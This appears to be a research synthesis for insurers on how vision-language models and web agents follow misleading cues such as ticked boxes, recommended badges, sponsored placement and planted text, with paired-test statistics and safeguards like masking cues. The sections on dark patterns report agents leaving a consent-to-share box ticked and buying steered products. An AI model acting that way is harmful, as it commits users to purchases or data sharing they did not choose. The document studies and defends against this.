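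The version trained without the veto won 64.2% of its comparisons, so the veto didn't improve overall quality. But clean text accounted for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without. One VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, ran both the checklist and the detectors, so a cue that misleads one could mislead the other.

The win rates come from another VLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which could have its own weaknesses. The researchers therefore also tested a final model, made by averaging the versions trained with and without the veto. They entered it in a public contest where people choose between pictures without knowing which generator made them. It was rated 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original FLUX.2-dev.

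## Web pages with options already selected

A web agent operates websites for a user, so its mistakes can lead to unwanted purchases, subscriptions or consents. The pages it visits often have an option already selected or promoted, such as a ticked box for insurance, a highlighted plan or a "recommended" badge. Dark patterns are designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 consumer protection agencies found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

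### From screenshot to click

Ersoy and colleagues found that popular web agents repeat the same three steps:

1. **Observe:** the agent collects a screenshot, the page's HTML code, its accessibility tree (a simplified description that browsers produce for assistive software), or some combination of these.
2. **Plan:** a language model receives this material with the user's goal and picks the next action.
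3. **Act:** software carries out the action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing.

The agent stops when its model judges that it has reached the goal. A ticked box is a visual cue only if the agent looks at a screenshot, because the page's code represents the tick as text, which a model can read without an image.

A model that takes a pre-marked exam still has to name an option, so it can avoid the mark's influence by ignoring it. But an agent that ignores a ticked box accepts it on pressing "Subscribe". To refuse, the agent has to notice the box, work out that the user wouldn't want it, and make an extra click. If it managed each step 80% of the time, it would refuse only about half of the unwanted extras (0.8³ ≈ 51%). If the insurer's claims form were a web page with "approve" preselected, an agent told to fill in the remaining fields and submit it could approve the claim without judging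 it.

### Six agents and a ticked consent box

For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. In the first phase, six agents carried out a task on each site. Four were general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that operated a browser through the open-source software Browser Use. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were built to operate computers. All six had the option to abandon a task.

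In the preselection test, the agent had to subscribe to a creator's store on a page where a box consenting to share the user's personal information for advertising was already ticked. All four Browser Use agents left it ticked. Operator and Claude Computer Use stopped to ask the user, which is safer but doesn't show that they had noticed the box. Tang and colleagues attribute such pauses to built-in rules that require confirmation before sensitive actions, including subscriptions. A user who confirmed the subscription without looking at the page would still have consented to the sharing.

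All six agents resisted a premium plan that the page labelled "Recommended" and displayed in larger, bolder type. But the user had asked for the basic plan, so the test doesn't show whether the badge would sway them when the user leaves the choice open. All six also avoided products with a countdown timer or a low-stock warning, but buying any other product counted as a pass. The agents often took the first or cheapest option, and may have done the same without the timer or warning.

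The contrast between the ticked box and the badge is therefore less clear-cut than it looks. It also rests on one website per design and one reported outcome per agent.

### Preselection on real shopping sites

A larger experiment found a similar contrast. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live websites, such as a preselected membership for $99.99 a year. Five agents attempted 313 tasks, and 29 people each did a sample of them. The table shows how often they avoided four of the nine kinds of dark pattern, in percent. "Emphasis" means the page made one option more prominent than the others.

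| Who did the task | Input | Preselection | Emphasis | Pop-up ad | Disguised ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Screen | 44 | 100 | 86 | 60 |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | Screenshot and code | 37 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenshot and code | 13 | 100 | 97 | 45 |
| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot and code | 33 | 100 | 93 | 47 |
| OpenAI's agent, based on GPT-4o | Screenshot | 24 | 95 | 66 | 84 |
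| Anthropic's agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot | 19 | 100 | 66 | 84 |

Every agent did worse than people on preselection, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Some failures may also be due to the instructions. One published sample task, a pizza order, includes the instruction to keep all other options as default. If a page with that kind of task had a preselected extra, an agent that left it in place would arguably be following instructions.

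Page code helped with pop-ups because it listed close buttons that were hard to see. It seems to have hurt with disguised advertisements, where Browser Use sometimes outlined a button but not the word "Advertisement" above it. Preselection showed no clear pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with code than with screenshots alone, but the two agents differed in other ways and the gap could be due to chance. Failure to see the ticked box is unlikely to be the main problem. DeepSeek V3 accepts only text, so in Tang and colleagues' test it must have read about the box in the code, and it still left the box ticked.

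*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared 600 generated tasks with clean versions of the same pages. It put preselected extras in the same category as hidden fees and items that a site adds to the basket. These tricks worked on people 54.5% of the time. On six agents that used screenshots, they worked between 50.0% (OpenAI's o3) and 86.2% (Claude Sonnet 4) of the time. On the clean pages, no agent ended up with the unwanted result.

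People fell for preselection or similar tricks more than half the time in all three studies, so human performance is a low standard for an agent to meet. Agents in *SusBench* avoided fake signs of popularity at least 92% of the time, but those in *DECEPTICON* fell for them 60% to 94% of the time. *DECEPTICON* used software to make the dark patterns harder to avoid after a trial agent had attempted the task, which may explain some of the difference.

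### Did the agents put the task before the user?

Tang and colleagues argue that agents fail because they put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. Their best evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned the ticked consent box in their reasoning but left it ticked. One wrote that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one".

Their own records suggest that this was not the usual reason. They listed "unaware of dark patterns" as a reason for failure 16 times, and noticing the pattern but considering it irrelevant to the task 5 times. An agent can't rank a risk below the task if it hasn't noticed the risk. Even the quoted remark sounds more like a misunderstanding than a trade-off, because the agent seems to take the tick for a step that somebody has already completed.

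The count isn't decisive because it comes from the agents' written reasoning, and an agent may have noticed a dark pattern without mentioning it. Operator also explained its reasoning only after the task, when the researchers asked.

Ersoy and colleagues found some support for the theory. They tested six agents, mostly with GPT-4o as the model, on mock websites where the researchers could switch each dark pattern on or off. The agents that completed the most tasks tended to fall for the most dark patterns. Browser Use completed 76% of tasks on clean pages and fell for 69% of dark patterns, while WebArena, an academic agent, completed 31% and fell for 15%.

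Unfinished tasks explain part of this gap, since an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy a warranty hidden there, but they don't explain all of it. The published breakdown implies that, among tasks completed with a dark pattern present, Browser Use fell for it in 77% and WebArena in 22%, although WebArena may have completed mainly the easier tasks. Competent agents aren't necessarily this susceptible. DoBrowser, a commercial agent, completed 73% of tasks on pages without dark patterns but fell for only 46% of dark patterns.

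Clear instructions only partly solve the problem, which suggests that wrong priorities aren't its only cause. The most effective prompts that Ersoy and colleagues tried, which explained step by step how to avoid a particular dark pattern, reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average. *Don't Click That* (2026), which tries to teach agents to resist deceptive pages, includes a rule never to assume that a pre-checked box is in the user's favour. That rule addresses cases where an agent mistakes a tick for a finished step, but it can't help an agent that overlooks the box.

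### When a person watches the agent

In the second phase of Tang and colleagues' study, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They avoided sharing data through the ticked box 33.3% of the time when working alone and 80.0% when supervising. These figures are consistent with 4 of 12 people and 8 of 10, so the improvement is large but uncertain.

The supervision was also easier than it would be in practice. Participants watched a recorded video of Operator, which they could pause. Letting the video run counted as approval and skipping it counted as disagreement, so nobody had to take over from a live agent. Operator was the most cautious of the six agents, and participants nearly always checked its work when it asked for confirmation. They would not get that prompt from an agent that submits the form without asking.

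Tang and colleagues say that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. In one of the tasks with a decline, the site required an unnecessary account. People avoided creating it 40% of the time when working alone and 25% of the time when supervising.

Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They still did better, partly because they often stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, whether or not they had spotted the manipulation. In 17 entries in their notes on successful supervision, the researchers wrote that the person missed the dark pattern because of the video's pace or the limited view.

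Operator's screen showed its plan beside the web page, and eight participants described switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Several looked only at the product it had selected, including one who said, "I did not even see other ones." A supervisor who follows only the agent's clicks could easily miss a box that was already ticked, because the agent never clicks it.

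### Badges, positions and sponsored products

Badges matter more when the user leaves the choice to the agent. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave three models a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and asked for a good choice for a typical person. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and number of reviews. They also randomly assigned the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining". The researchers then fitted this model to the choices:

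P(product j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

Here Uⱼ is the sum of the effects of product j's position, labels, price, ratings and general appeal. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to a product's score, so the model was exp(1.045) ≈ 2.8 times as likely to choose it as an identical product directly below. The next table shows each model's chance of choosing a product when all eight are identical, calculated from the published position effects. Without position effects, every chance would be 12.5%.

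| Model | Most favoured place | Chance (%) | Least favoured place | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37 | Bottom row, third column | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27 | Bottom row, first column | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20 | Bottom row, second column | 6 |

The "Overall Pick" label made the models more likely to choose a product, and the "Sponsored" label made them less likely. The labels were assigned at random, so "Overall Pick" gave no information about the product itself. In a real shop, it might reflect sales or returns and deserve some weight.

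The position effect is harder to defend. It remained strong when the models received a ranked text list with no image, so it isn't specifically visual, and telling them to ignore position didn't significantly reduce it. The preferences also weren't stable, as an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched it from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

Much newer models still have trouble with position. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built mock marketplaces in which one product was best on every criterion the user had stated. The agents received both a screenshot and a text description of the page's interactive elements. When the researchers switched on eight kinds of commercial steering, which always favoured other products, the best product's share of purchases fell from 78.6% to 17.3% across five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

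They also tested each kind of steering separately on GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting, with 60 shopping trips each.

| Steering on the page | Trips ending with the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Sponsored placement | 38 |
| Ranking that favours other products | 45 |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 54 |
| Trust badges and prominent ratings | 58 |
| All eight kinds | 31 |

Sponsored placement probably did harm in *CAVEAT* because sponsored products appeared near the top of the results, not because they were labelled as sponsored. That would explain why Allouah and colleagues, who varied the label separately from the position, found that models avoid sponsored products. When Li, Epperson and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the number of trips on which the agent looked at it rose from 45 to 60, but the number on which the agent bought it rose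 from 0 to 48. Greater visibility alone can't explain the purchases, since the agent had already looked at the product on most trips without buying it.

Preselected extras did less harm than in the 2025 studies, but the scoring was different. A trip counted as a success if the agent bought the best product in a form that met the request, so an unwanted extra might not have counted as a failure if it broke none of the user's stated requirements.

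With all eight kinds of steering switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product on 51.7% of trips at its low reasoning setting and 90.0% at its high one. Cuvin and colleagues had concluded that larger models and more reasoning make agents easier to manipulate, but that no longer looks like a general rule. The improvement depended on the size of the shop, however. In a shop with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, the agent at its high setting found the best product on 90% of trips without steering. With steering, it stopped at the first page of results on all 50 trips and never found the best product.

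## How to test a system for dependence on cues

GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to steering depended on how many pages of products the shop had, and Claude Haiku's resistance to a marked exam answer depended on the style of the mark. Rates from published tests are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle insurance claims. To find out how its system responds to a handler's tick, an insurer has to run a paired test on its own forms, comparing the model's answers to the same claim with the tick, without it, and with it moved. This takes a few hundred forms and some image editing, but no access to the model's internals.

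### The test, step by step

1. List the cues in real inputs. Someone reads a random sample of recent forms and notes everything that points to a decision, such as ticks, stamps, sticky notes and boxes that software fills in by default. For each kind of cue, they also note what it looks like, who made it and how often it was right. If a kind of cue appears on none of 300 random forms, it is probably on fewer than 1% of forms overall.
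2. Settle the right answers. Experienced adjusters decide each test claim from the evidence without seeing the earlier handler's tick. Otherwise the tick could influence the answers that the insurer will score the model against.
3. Make four versions of every form, as in the table below.
4. Give the model each version several times, in random order and always in a new conversation. Use the settings and the model version that the insurer plans to deploy.
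5. Record every answer, including refusals and answers that software can't interpret, and any mention of the cue in the explanation.
6. In a separate conversation, ask the model which box has a tick, to check that it notices the cue.

| Version | What the form shows | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | Both boxes empty | The model's accuracy on its own |
| Correct cue | A tick beside the right decision | How much the cue helps |
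| Wrong cue | The same tick beside the wrong decision | How much the cue harms |
| Neutral mark | The same tick in the margin, beside neither decision | The effect of the extra ink |

Without the neutral version, the insurer couldn't tell whether a wrong tick had misled the model or only distracted it. The insurer should also process all four versions with the same software and save them in the same file format. Feng and colleagues found that JPEG compression too slight for people to notice changed the results of tests that use marked images.

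About half of the test claims should be sound, even if 90% are sound in practice. If nearly all were sound, a model that approved every claim would look accurate and resistant to wrong ticks.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues recommend recording, on the same items, whether the model follows a cue and whether it acknowledges the cue, with separate records for image cues and text cues. The insurer needs both measurements to work out the rate of silent failures, in which the model follows a cue without acknowledging it.

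### Why an accuracy score misses the problem

Suppose the model follows the tick with probability f and otherwise answers on its own with accuracy a. If the tick is right with probability p, then

accuracy = fp + (1 − f)a

With f = 0.6 and a = 0.8, accuracy is 0.89 when handlers are right 95% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) and 0.62 when they are right half the time. In the first case, the ticks make the model look 9 percentage points more accurate than it is on its own. The formula is equivalent to a + f(p − a), so following ticks raises the score whenever the handlers are more accurate than the model.

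The harm is concentrated in the claims that the handler got wrong. On those, the model errs every time it follows the tick and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so its error rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%, compared with 20% without the tick. But if handlers are right 95% of the time, these errors affect only 3.4% of all claims, and the overall score doesn't show them.

The accuracy gap between the paired versions equals f, because accuracy is f + (1 − f)a with a correct tick and (1 − f)a with a wrong one. The formula fits one of Rahimiakbar and colleagues' results fairly well. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the polygon pictures, a was 0.5 and the gap gives f = 0.87. The formula then predicts 93.5% accuracy with helpful marks and 6.5% with misleading ones, close to the measured 91% and 4%.

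The formula assumes that the model follows the tick equally often whether the tick is right or wrong, and whether or not the model would have got the claim right on its own. The 68% figure also assumes that the model alone is as accurate on the handlers' mistakes as on other claims. These assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, because people and models probably find some of the same claims hard, and cues seem to have more influence when the picture is unclear. Suppose most of the handlers' mistakes are on unclear claims, where the model follows the tick 80% of the time and is right only 60% of the time on its own. Its error rate on those mistakes is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88%. The test forms should therefore include claims that handlers actually got wrong.

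### The best model depends on how often cues mislead

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) shows the same effect across 40 open VLMs. Its benchmark, CueDial, has 32,621 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Sometimes a cue suggests the wrong answer. The cue may be text, such as a sentence on the photograph denying that a visible object is there, or the scene itself, such as a plate and fork when the question is about a knife that isn't there.

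CueDial varies the share d of questions with a misleading cue, from 0 to 0.5. Half of each test set consists of ordinary questions with one answer, say "no". The other half all have the opposite answer, and d determines how many of those come with a misleading cue. The balance of "yes" and "no" therefore stays the same as d changes. A model's expected error is

error = e₀ + d × (e₁ − e₂)

For each model, e₀ is the error rate on questions without a misleading cue, e₁ is the error rate on misleading questions, and e₂ is the error rate on questions that have the same answers as the misleading ones but no misleading cue. A model's overall error rate is a straight line in d, the share of questions that are misleading, so the lines for two models cross at most once. In an invented example, model A errs on 5% of ordinary questions and 65% of misleading ones, while model B errs on 12% and 20%. A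 has the lower overall error rate until about 13% of the questions are misleading. When half the questions are misleading, A errs on 35% of all questions and B on 16%.

Mohammad and Younis also propose a way to choose a model without running every candidate on the new task. Their method, SRA, picks the model with the lowest value of

score = ordinary error + reliance × estimated share of misleading questions

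Reliance is how much more error a model makes after an edit that adds a misleading cue than after a control edit that doesn't mislead. It is measured once per model, on 100 labelled photographs. If there are several kinds of cue, the score has one such term for each kind.

They drew 30 test sets of 200 questions at each of 11 values of d. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chosen model's error was than that of the best of the 40 models, at the value of d where the method did worst. The last column gives the result of choosing the model most confident in its answers to the new questions.

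| Cue | Image source | Lowest ordinary error | SRA | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence denying the object | AMBER | 16.7 | 2.8 | 31.7 |
| Sentence denying the object | COCO | 25.9 | 2.7 | 33.6 |
| Handwritten sticker | SCAM | 4.9 | 4.9 | 39.5 |
| Digitally added sticker word | SynthSCAM | 6.9 | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| Scene | COCO | 2.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Scene | LVIS | 9.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Scene | OpenImages | 9.6 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
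| Scene | Objects365 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 |

The best model changes with d. The model with the lowest ordinary error fell almost 26 points behind when sentences denied visible objects. Confidence was an even worse guide in those cases, because misled models stayed confident.

SRA did better than ordinary error in four of the eight rows, the same in two and worse in two. For the scene cues, it also received the true value of d, which a deployer would have to estimate.

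In a further test, Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions before running the models on new images, for which 80% of the questions were misleading. On Objects365 and OpenImages, the model chosen using SRA had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. They had also predicted an improvement on COCO, but the errors were nearly equal (6.4% and 6.6%). Most of COCO's misleading questions were easy for nearly every model.

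SRA chose Qwen2.5-VL-7B on every misleading test set, but so would a fixed rule of using the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE, an older benchmark. This makes SRA's success on the other two collections less impressive. SRA did better than the fixed rule across a wider mix of tests, where its choices were on average 2.2 points behind the best model, compared with 4.4 points for the rule's choice.

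An insurer with a single task may not need SRA. The method needs 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the new task to calibrate its estimate of d. On OpenImages and Objects365, choosing the model that made the fewest errors on 650 such items came within 0.4 points of SRA. Measuring reliance once should be more useful to a company that has many models and many tasks to match.

The sticker photographs come from a separate benchmark, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an object beside a sticky note with the name of something else handwritten on it. A clean copy of each photograph covers the word in the colour of the note, leaving the blank note as a neutral mark. When the models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on the clean copies to 97% on the originals, while Gemma 3 12B's fell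 from 99% to 52%. Testing on the clean copies alone would have missed this difference. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Suppose the insurer tests 200 forms. On 30 of them the model is right only with the correct tick, and on 10 it is right only with the wrong tick. McNemar's test uses just these 40 forms, because the others don't show which version the model does better on. If it made no difference where the tick was, the 40 should split roughly evenly. With b = 30 and c = 10, the test statistic is

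(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.002, so the tick almost certainly affects the answers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here, that version gives 9.0 and a probability of about 0.003.

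Both versions are approximations that work badly when few items change. When b + c is below 25, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact calculation instead, which treats each changed item as a fair coin toss. Under that calculation, a split of 9 to 1 has a p-value of about 0.02.

Testing several kinds of tick also raises the chance of a false positive, since about one in 20 comparisons will give a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold even if no tick has any effect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three prompts on the same documents. It first used Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test to three or more conditions, then compared the prompts in pairs and adjusted the results for the number of comparisons. The insurer can do the same with its four versions.

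A small probability doesn't mean a large effect. The same 30 and 10 forms would give the same test result in a sample of 2,000, but the accuracy gap would be 1 point instead of 10. A small test can also easily miss a real gap. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a comparison in which 18 of 200 items changed in one direction and 17 in the other. That test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more, so it couldn't rule out a gap of 5.

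Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a small gap at the 0.05 threshold, it is approximately

items needed = 7.85 × share of items that change / gap²

If the system gets 20% of the forms right in only one version, the insurer needs about 160 forms to detect a gap of 10 points and about 1,700 to detect one of 3 points. Using the same forms in both versions keeps these numbers down. In 40 comparisons of language models, a formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the formula for paired samples.

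The calculation assumes that the forms are independent. Forms from the same repair shop or handler may resemble each other, and then 200 forms provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. When Kotawala accounted for the fact that exam questions on the same subject are related, the number of neighbouring leaderboard ranks that the data couldn't separate rose from 4 to 6 out of 9.

### Choices that change the result

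The insurer should first measure run-to-run noise. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note that a model's written reasoning can differ between runs even with greedy decoding. They therefore made each comparison within a single run, and their margins of error don't cover variation between runs.

The insurer can check for random changes by running the unmarked forms twice. If 16 of the 200 answers change between right and wrong, then roughly 16 of the 40 changes in the McNemar example are probably noise. Random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they don't create an accuracy gap on average, but they do inflate a plain count of changed answers. Repeated runs don't add forms to the sample, so for McNemar's test the insurer can use the most common answer over an odd number of runs as the single answer for each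 version of a form.

The tester must also choose which items to count. Rahimiakbar and colleagues counted only items that the model had answered correctly without cues. This rule leaves out the hard items, where an independent opinion is most useful and a cue may have the most influence. It removed half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's polygon pictures.

The same rule can exaggerate a cue's effect. Suppose a model ignores ticks and guesses between two options, so it gets about half of the unmarked forms right. If the insurer keeps only those forms and adds wrong ticks, the model will get about half of them wrong, which looks like a cue-following rate of 50%. Running the same forms again without ticks would expose the mistake, because the model would still get about half of them wrong. The insurer should report the results for all forms first. On that full set, it can measure cue following as the increase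 in how often the model picks a wrong option when that option is ticked.

Errors in the answer key also affect the results. Mohammad and Younis had Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the tested models, check the questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label. It judged the label wrong in 722 of 837 cases, and a person who checked a sample agreed with it on 24 of 27 such cases. Removing the doubtful questions reduced the error of SRA's choice on one group of OpenImages tests from 18.4% to 9.1%. An insurer could ask a second adjuster to review every claim on which all the models disagree with the first adjuster. It should include some randomly chosen claims, because the review would otherwise miss mistakes that the models share with the first adjuster.

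Editing can leave traces. Mohammad and Younis used software to erase objects from 100 photographs, and an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of them. Leaving out those 20 lowered the models' average reliance on the scene from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed the models' ranking. To measure the effect of editing itself, they also repainted empty parts of the background. This shifted two small models' answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by adding ticks to unmarked forms. If it has to erase real ticks, it should also repaint an empty part of the form as a control.

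Planted cues may not work like natural ones. SCAM allows a direct comparison, because a third copy of each photograph has the word typed onto the note digitally. Averaged over the models that answer in text, the handwritten word misled the model on 325 photographs and the typed word on 297, but only 201 photographs were in both groups. For these models, typed words gave a good estimate of the overall rate but poorly predicted which photographs would mislead them. Among older models like CLIP, which only match pictures to captions, the typed word was clearly more misleading (495 photographs against 359). Typed words also gave an inaccurate rate for some models that answer in text, such as Gemma 3 12B, which scored 65% with typed words and 52% with handwritten ones.

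The type of planted cue also matters. Mohammad and Younis ranked models by how much a pasted word naming another object misled them, and this ranking closely matched the one under real stickers. The rank correlation was 0.93 (1 is a perfect match) for nine models they hadn't used to design the method. When they instead measured reliance with sentences denying an object, the correlation across models was −0.50, even though both cues are text on a photograph. Reliance in yes/no answers also didn't predict how much stickers affected the same models when they named the object in their own words. An insurer whose system writes a paragraph about each claim should therefore test it by having it write paragraphs.

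Testing several designs of the same cue is better than testing only one. For six models, a new style of pasted sentence changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as expected from the results for a single earlier style.

### What to report and when to block

A useful test report contains:

- the model version, settings and date, and how the insurer chose the forms
- each kind of cue, how often it appears in real inputs and how often it is right
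- accuracy in all four versions for each style of mark, with refusals counted separately
- the numbers b and c, and the accuracy gap with its margin of error
- how often the model followed a wrong cue, and how often its explanation mentioned the cue when it did and when it didn't
- how many answers changed between identical runs

No single accuracy gap is acceptable for every use, because the harm depends on how often the cue is wrong and what each error costs. Let g be the accuracy that the model gains from a correct tick and h the accuracy that it loses with a wrong one, both compared with the unmarked form. Let K be the cost when the model agrees with a handler's mistake, and L the cost of a needless review when it disagrees with a handler who was right. Compared with the same model on forms without ticks, showing it the ticks costs an extra

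(1 − p) × h × K − p × g × L

per claim. Because the test measures g and h directly, this formula doesn't need the assumption that the model follows ticks equally often on easy and hard claims. It does assume that the test forms resemble the claims on which handlers are right and wrong.

Suppose the model scores 80% on unmarked forms, 82% with correct ticks and 72% with wrong ones, which is the 10-point gap in the McNemar example. With L at $100, the extra cost per claim is:

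| Handlers right (p) | Missed mistake costs $500 | Missed mistake costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −$1.58 | −$0.38 |
| 95% | $0.10 | $6.10 |
| 90% | $2.20 | $14.20 |
| 50% | $19.00 | $79.00 |

A negative figure means that the ticks save money on average, because the needless reviews they prevent would have cost more than the missed mistakes they cause. The ticks do net harm when K/L is greater than pg / ((1 − p)h). In this example, they do net harm if a missed mistake costs more than 4.75 times as much as a needless review when handlers are right 95% of the time, or almost 25 times as much when they are right 99% of the time.

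The insurer can't use the handlers' record for a mark that a claimant could have added. If a dishonest claimant added the tick, p is close to 0 and the cost is about h × K, or $160 per claim in the right-hand column. Average costs are also a poor guide where an error could injure someone, so a hospital would do better to set a maximum for h.

The decision whether to hide the ticks from the system should allow for the uncertainty in the test. Suppose handlers are right 95% of the time, a missed mistake costs $2,000 and the insurer will accept an extra cost of up to $8 per claim. The estimated extra cost of $6.10 is below that limit. But with 200 forms, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. If the true gap is 16 points and g and h are larger in the same proportion, the extra cost is $9.76. Because this is over the limit, the insurer should hide the ticks until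 a larger test brings the upper estimate below $8.

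## Safeguards in deployment

If the insurer hides the ticks, the model can't follow them. No other safeguard guarantees this, but hiding a mark also hides any evidence it carries. The other safeguards leave the mark visible and rely on a second answer, a better prompt, further training or a human reviewer to limit its influence.

### Keep the cue from the model

It is usually best to send the unannotated original, such as the form before the handler marked it or the scan without its layer of arrows. If only a marked copy exists, the insurer can crop out the decision boxes or cover them with a blank patch. The patch has to cover both boxes on every form, because covering only the ticked box would show which one the handler had chosen. The insurer also has to look for other traces of the decision, such as "fine to pay" written in the margin or a PDF text layer that records the selected box.

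Removing a misleading cue works much better than making it less conspicuous. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) took 600 images with misleading text added and edited only the area around that text. Averaged over two open models, accuracy was 57% with the text and 89% without it. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy to only 65% on average. Deleting the text, covering it or replacing it with harmless or meaningless characters raised accuracy to 87%.

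How much evidence masking removes depends on what else the mark shows. Covering the handler's tick hides no information about the damage, but covering the ruler hides the only measurement of the scratch. Masking is easiest when a workplace rule separates the marks from the evidence, as with the exam scripts, where only the markers could write in red.

When nobody knows in advance which text is misleading, software has to choose what to hide. Lu and colleagues' method, QuISE, works in four steps:

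1. The model lists the text in the image and picks out anything that might affect its answer. A separate text-recognition program finds where that text is.
2. Software replaces the text with words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture. It makes two copies with different replacement words.
3. The model answers the question for each copy.
4. If the two answers agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the model's answer to the unedited image.

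The table shows accuracy in percent on 8,558 images with misleading text. The prompt in the middle column had the model inspect suspicious text and logos before answering.

| Model | No defence | Prompt | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the misleading text had caused and turned about 1% of right answers into wrong ones. Lu and colleagues' conclusion that it preserves performance on clean images holds only when the question doesn't depend on text. On three sets of photographs of aircraft, food and everyday objects, none of 9,006 answers changed for the worse. On questions that required reading a sign or label, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 80% of its original score, and only 40% with a single edited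 copy and no agreement rule. A claims form is mostly text, so the loss there could be large.

The last step also needs changing when the model is used for a second opinion. When the two copies produce different answers, QuISE falls back on the image that still contains the misleading text. That makes sense for a street sign, since the disagreement suggests that the model needed the text. An insurer should send such a claim to a person instead. QuISE also handles only text, so it would leave a tick or an arrow in place.

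### Answer without the cue, then with it

A cue that may contain real evidence is worth showing to the model, but only after it has answered without the cue. If the answer then changes, a person reviews the case.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims and the handlers are right on 95% of them. The model is right 80% of the time on its own, and when it sees a tick, it follows the tick 60% of the time. The table compares three rules for sending a claim to review.

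| | All claims | Answer given with the tick visible differs from the tick | The model's two answers differ | Blind answer differs from the tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler right | 950 | 76 | 114 | 190 |
| Handler wrong | 50 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92 | 138 | 230 |

When the model answers once, with the handler's tick visible, it exposes 16 of the 50 mistakes. When it answers once with the tick and once without, reviewing the claims on which the two answers differ exposes 24. Comparing the answer it gives without seeing the tick to the tick itself exposes 40. On the other 10 claims, the model makes the same mistake as the handler even without seeing the tick.

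All three rules need 5.75 reviews for each mistake they expose, so the second answer doesn't make the reviews more productive in this example. It may even select the wrong claims, because a rule based only on changed answers would skip those where the model keeps its answer after seeing a contrary tick, and the model probably has clearer evidence in those cases. A tick is already somebody's answer, so the insurer should compare it with the blind answer and doesn't need a second pass. The second pass is useful for an arrow or an earlier report, which may add evidence, because it shows whether the addition changed the model's conclusion.

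The blind comparison produces 190 false alarms, which cost $19,000 at the earlier figure of $100 per needless review. If the reviewers recognise all 40 mistakes, the insurer saves $20,000 when a missed mistake costs $500 and $80,000 when it costs $2,000. The check barely covers its cost in the first case. Random variation can also add reviews in a two-pass system. If 8% of answers change between identical runs, about 80 claims in 1,000 would go to review even if no form had a tick.

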